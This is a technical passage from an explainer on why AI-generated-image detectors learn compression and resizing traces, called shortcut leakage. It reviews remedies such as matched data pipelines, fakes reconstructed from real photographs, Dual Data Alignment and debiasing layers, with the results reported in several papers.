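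*Explaining AI-Image Detection* checked heatmaps by blurring the highlighted region and measuring how much the detector's score changed. It compared 17 kinds of map with a random one. For the final detector, 12 did better than the random map on photographs with a local AI edit, but only 8 did on fully generated pictures, where the evidence can be anywhere. For an earlier detector, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, no map did better than the random one on the edited photographs. Filling the region with a uniform colour instead of blurring it reversed the earlier detector's results for one family of maps.

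## Which changes to the data or the training remove the leak?

A remedy has to break the link between trace and label or stop the model from using the trace. The common remedies differ in how fully they do so:

| Remedy | Link between trace and label | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Collect both classes through one pipeline | Never arises from processing | Differences between the subjects, such as picture shape |
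| Select matched pictures | Disappears for the matched properties | Links with properties that nobody matched |
| Convert every file in the same way | Disappears for the last processing step | Traces of earlier steps |
| Crop or compress at random | Weakens | A smaller difference in how common each trace is |
| Train the model to ignore traces | Stays in the data | Traces that the training didn't cover |

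### One pipeline or matched pictures

A developer who can still collect pictures should photograph barns and churches with the same cameras and save them with the same settings. In the Henry Ford X-rays, shared sources largely prevented contrast and sharpness from revealing the class. But using the same cameras and settings can't remove differences that come from the subjects. Photographers may hold the phone upright for church towers and sideways for barns, and a padding script would then add black bars that differ between the two classes.

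If the pictures already exist, the developer can select a matched subset. In the earlier example, 400 barns and 100 churches had black bars, and 100 barns and 400 churches didn't. Keeping 100 pictures from each of these four groups lowers Cramér's V from 0.6 to 0 but discards 600 of the 1,000 pictures. The developer can instead keep them all and count each picture in the two larger groups a quarter as much during training. Neither method works if a group is empty, as in the COVID-19 data set that took each class from its own source.

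Removing the leak can be worth losing training data. Grommelt and colleagues discarded more than three quarters of their GenImage training images to match format and size, and average accuracy still rose.

### Why resizing and random changes fall short

Resizing every picture to one shape hides the original dimensions but leaves resampling traces, and random crops can make these worse. *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in an earlier detector by Corvi and colleagues. During training, a script cut out between 8 and 100% of each picture's area and resized the crop to 256 by 256 pixels. All the fakes were already that size, so the script could only enlarge their crops. Many of the real photographs were larger. In a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, the script would shrink any crop that covers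 more than about 21% of the area, which is about 85% of crops.

The detector learned this difference. When the researchers shrank 500 fakes, its scores moved sharply towards "real", and when they enlarged 500 real photographs, its scores moved towards "fake". Random cropping removed the position cue from the skin lesion pictures because it made position unpredictable, but here the crops added a different trace to each class.

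Random JPEG compression makes the classes overlap without making them equal. Suppose the real photographs are JPEG files, the fakes have never been compressed, and a script compresses each training picture with a probability of 50%:

| Earlier compressions | Real photographs | Fakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% |
| One | 50% | 50% |
| Two | 50% | 0% |

A network that could count compressions would correctly classify every picture compressed zero times or twice, but would do no better than chance on those compressed once, so its accuracy would be 75%. Compressing every picture would still leak the class, because all the real photographs would then have two compressions and all the fakes one. In practice, a strong second compression can hide much of the first, so a network would probably be less accurate than this.

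### A repair that moved the cue

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (July 2026) shows what can go wrong when a developer converts only one class of images to another format. The researchers wanted a detector that could recognise generated photographs in reviews on an online marketplace. The marketplace had saved its 169,751 real photographs as WebP, while the 16,776 fakes were JPEGs. A detector trained on these files was almost perfect until the researchers saved the test fakes as WebP too.

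For their first repair, they saved the training fakes as WebP at quality 80, left the real photographs unchanged and retrained the detector. Its PR-AUC was 0.9976 when the test fakes were converted the same way. But on the original JPEG fakes, its median predicted probability of being fake was 0.0004, and it detected 24.7% of them.

The researchers' WebP conversion had replaced one difference between the training fakes and the real photographs with another, because it left traces in the fakes that the photographs lacked. The detector had apparently learned to treat those traces as the sign of a fake, and the original JPEG fakes didn't have them.

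For the second repair, the researchers resized every picture in both classes to 1,200 pixels on its longer side and saved it as WebP at quality 80. They also removed 44 hand-designed measurements of fine pixel patterns from the detector's input, because these respond strongly to compression. To see which change had helped, they trained each of the four combinations three times and measured the average PR-AUC on the original files:

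| | Only fakes converted | Both classes converted |
|---|---|---|
| With pixel measurements | 0.680 | 0.892 |
| Without pixel measurements | 0.716 | 0.857 |

Converting both classes raised the PR-AUC by 0.176 on average, while removing the measurements made no difference on average. The measurements hurt performance when only the fakes were converted but improved it when both classes were, so the researchers kept them in the final detector.

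The original files are an imperfect test, because the real ones are still WebP and the fakes JPEG. Any remaining tendency to associate JPEG with fakes would raise the score. The researchers therefore also gave 3,000 test files one of eight compression treatments, chosen without regard to class. The final detector's PR-AUC was 0.9769, compared with 0.8459 for the first repair. (Half of these files were fakes, so the figures aren't comparable with those in the table.)

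After the shared conversion, the 44 measurements alone still predicted the class with a PR-AUC of 0.7145, compared with 0.254 for guessing. The researchers attribute this to remaining traces of the files' history. But the measurements could also reflect real traces of the generators, so the PR-AUC doesn't show how much of the leak was left.

The researchers also considered saving both classes as JPEG, but saw that this could create a new cue. The fakes already had JPEG's grid of 8 by 8 pixel blocks, starting in the top left corner, and a second compression would align with that grid. The real photographs had lost any such grid when the marketplace converted them to WebP, so two aligned JPEG compressions would mark a picture as fake.

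As a precaution, the researchers wrote a script that shifts each picture by a random 0 to 7 pixels before compression. If the shift is random both horizontally and vertically, the old and new compression grids coincide in only 1 in 64 fakes. But the fakes would still contain traces of the old, displaced grid, which a network might detect. The researchers never ran this version, so how well the shift works is unknown.

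### Making the fakes from the real photographs

Researchers can make each fake from a real photograph, so that both have the same content, size and shape. Sundara Rajan and colleagues did this by passing 179,257 photographs through the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model, without any generation step. Such a model generates a picture as a small set of numbers, which the second half of the autoencoder, the decoder, turns into pixels. Because every picture the model generates goes through the decoder, a detector that recognises the decoder's traces should recognise fully generated pictures too.

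They compared the result with Corvi and colleagues' detector, which had the same type of network and the same real photographs but used fakes generated from captions. In a second version, each training batch contained every photograph together with its own reconstruction, cropped in the same place. The table shows the percentage of pictures each detector classified correctly after random compression, resizing, blur and colour changes:

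| Test pictures | Fakes from captions | Reconstructed fakes | Reconstructed fakes, in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 98.4 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| Stable Diffusion | 77.8 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| Midjourney | 50.5 | 70.7 | 72.4 |
| Playground | 24.3 | 61.3 | 76.4 |

All three detectors had trained with random compression and blur, so these changes alone did not make up for the poorly matched fakes. Reconstruction also reduced the amount of data needed. With 1,000 real and 1,000 fake training pictures, the reconstruction-based detector caught 83.4% of fakes at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 46.5% for the caption-based version.

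The researchers also replaced the photographs with abstract patterns drawn by short computer programs. A detector trained on these patterns and their reconstructions still caught at least 98% of unprocessed fakes from every generator tested, although it recognised only 85% of real photographs. The difference between the classes therefore seems to matter more than what the pictures show.

B-Free, the detector in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, goes a step further by including the generation step. The researchers gave 51,517 photographs to a diffusion model that normally repaints a marked area, but marked nothing, so the model regenerated the same scene. They also had it replace objects, and in some versions they restored the original background around the new object. This produced six fakes per photograph. They trained on large crops without resizing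 and compared several kinds of fake:

| Training fakes | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from captions | 61.9% | 0.935 |
| Reconstructed by the autoencoder | 80.7% | 0.946 |
| Regenerated by the diffusion model | 81.4% | 0.947 |
| Regenerated, with some objects replaced | 92.2% | 0.980 |
| More replacements and stronger random changes | 96.4% | 0.993 |

Matching the content raised accuracy by about 19 points but AUROC by only about 0.01. The caption-based detector already ranked fakes above real photographs nearly as well as the content-matched one, but many of its scores were on the wrong side of the fixed 0.5 threshold. Matching therefore helped mostly by shifting the scores relative to that threshold. Replacing objects also improved the ranking. B-Free still has some bias, though. Ricker and colleagues found that it reacted to compression on one pair of data sets.

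### Differences that reconstruction leaves

A reconstruction doesn't keep every property of the original file. Some of the real photographs used by Sundara Rajan and colleagues had WebP traces, which the autoencoder may not have reproduced. When the researchers compressed new fakes as WebP, the detector's scores moved sharply towards "real". The detector trained on abstract patterns was much less affected, because those patterns had never been WebP files.

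Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, point to a related difference in fine detail. JPEG compression removes much of it from photographs, but an autoencoder adds some back, so the fakes have more fine detail than the originals. Their method, Dual Data Alignment, has three steps:

1. Reconstruct the photograph with an autoencoder.
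2. Express both pictures as sums of wave patterns, and replace the reconstruction's finest patterns with those of the photograph.
3. Blend the two pictures pixel by pixel, using a random share *r* of the photograph:

$$x_{\text{mix}}=r\,x_{\text{real}}+(1-r)\,x_{\text{fake}}.$$

For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 100 in the photograph and 108 in the reconstruction, and *r* is 0.25, the blended pixel has a brightness of 106. The blended image still counts as a fake, but it differs less from the photograph than the reconstruction does.

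When Chen and colleagues trained the same network with their aligned fakes instead of plain reconstructions, balanced accuracy rose from 86.2% to 95.5% on GenImage, whose fakes they had compressed to match the photographs, and from 62.8% to 74.3% on Chameleon. This is good evidence that plain reconstruction leaves a harmful difference. However, replacing the finest patterns also removes any traces that the generator left in them.

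### Too few kinds of fake

A detector trained on fakes from one reconstruction method learns only the traces of that method. Sundara Rajan and colleagues' two detectors caught 9.6% and 25.9% of pictures from FLUX, whose autoencoder has a very different design. Training on fakes from several similar autoencoders doesn't help much. Chen and colleagues' detector averaged 90.6% accuracy when trained on fakes from one autoencoder and 89.3% when trained on fakes from three.

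In May 2026, Li and colleagues named this limitation "artifact bias" and added a second kind of fake. They shrank each photograph to a quarter of its width and height, then enlarged it back to its original size with SRGAN, a generative adversarial network. A detector trained only on autoencoder fakes did better on images from diffusion models, while one trained only on SRGAN fakes did better on images from adversarial networks.

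Mixing both kinds of fake in one training set didn't combine these strengths. Li and colleagues attribute this to conflicting training signals, but their measurements support that explanation only weakly. The cosine similarity between the two signals averaged 0.015, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite, so the signals were mostly unrelated rather than opposed. The researchers instead trained a separate detector on each kind, froze both detectors and trained a small network to combine them.

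With the same encoder, DINOv2, the combination raised average accuracy over Dual Data Alignment from 72.5% to 89.8% on pictures from adversarial networks, and from 90.0% to 92.2% on pictures from diffusion models. With the newer DINOv3, the gain on pictures from adversarial networks was much smaller, from 89.2% to 94.1%. In one benchmark, however, the DINOv2 version caught only 72.1% of FLUX's pictures, while Dual Data Alignment caught 89.9%. Restored pictures also carry traces of enlargement, so a detector trained on them might mistake enlarged real photographs for fakes.

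### Training a model to ignore traces

If the data can't be repaired, the developer can try to make the model less sensitive to traces. *Invisible Shortcuts* tests two ways to do this with a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. The first adds random colour changes, blur and conversion to greyscale during training. Blur alone made the network less sensitive to processing traces but had little effect on its sensitivity to camera traces. Using all three together reduced its sensitivity to both.

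The second method adds a linear layer to the finished network. The researchers recompressed ImageNet pictures with various JPEG settings and alternated between two steps. First, they trained a classifier to recover the settings from the layer's output. Then they froze the classifier and trained the layer to move the classifier's predictions towards equal probabilities for all settings. The layer also had to push apart the outputs for pictures with the same settings and keep each output close to the network's original one.

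| | Neither | Random changes | Added layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG settings recovered (guessing: 17%) | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Resizing recovered (guessing: 33%) | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Camera manufacturer recovered (guessing: 11%) | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Effect of JPEG settings on recognition (points) | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Effect of resizing on recognition (points) | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
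| ImageNet accuracy | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

The effects on recognition are the differences in accuracy between the helpful and harmful arrangements described earlier. Although the researchers trained the added layer only with JPEG settings, it also reduced sensitivity to resizing and camera manufacturer. Each method lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and using both lowered it by 1.7 points. Even then, a classifier could still predict all three properties better than chance.

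The random changes also raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, from 26.4% to 30.0%. This gain doesn't prove that the network had been relying on processing traces, because training on greyscale and blurred pictures may help with drawings for other reasons.

These experiments used the weak links between image processing and class that occur naturally in ImageNet, so they don't show that either method can overcome a strong leak. The added layer could learn to remove compression traces without removing content because the researchers had chosen the JPEG settings independently of the class. A developer can't choose which hospital each X-ray comes from. If every positive X-ray came from one hospital, a layer trained to hide the hospital would also hide signs of the disease.

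Reducing sensitivity can also be the wrong goal for detectors of AI-generated images, because they need fine pixel patterns. Repairing the data is safer for these detectors.

### Choosing a remedy and testing it again

The developer should prefer remedies that remove the link from the data over those that only weaken it or try to make the model ignore it. Each one needs its own retest:

1. **Collect both classes through one pipeline.** Run the metadata-only baseline on the new files, and train a classifier on the final pixels with the object hidden. Either can reveal differences that come from the subjects.
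2. **Match existing pictures, or make fakes from real photographs.** Repeat the baseline with properties that weren't used for matching. Test detectors on generators with a different design from the one that made the training fakes, and on enlarged and recompressed real photographs.
3. **Convert every file in the same way.** Test the model on unconverted files, and on files whose format and quality are independent of the class. Train a small classifier to recover the original format from the converted pixels.
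4. **Crop or compress at random.** Change the trace in one class at a time and measure how the scores move.
5. **Train the model to ignore traces.** Train a new classifier, including a nonlinear one, to recover them from the model's output, because the one used in training may have missed some. Then measure accuracy on pictures where the trace points to the wrong class.

A developer can combine these remedies, for example by matching image sizes, saving every file with the same settings and then adding random compression. The developer should retest after the last change, since resizing or resaving the images can create a new trace.
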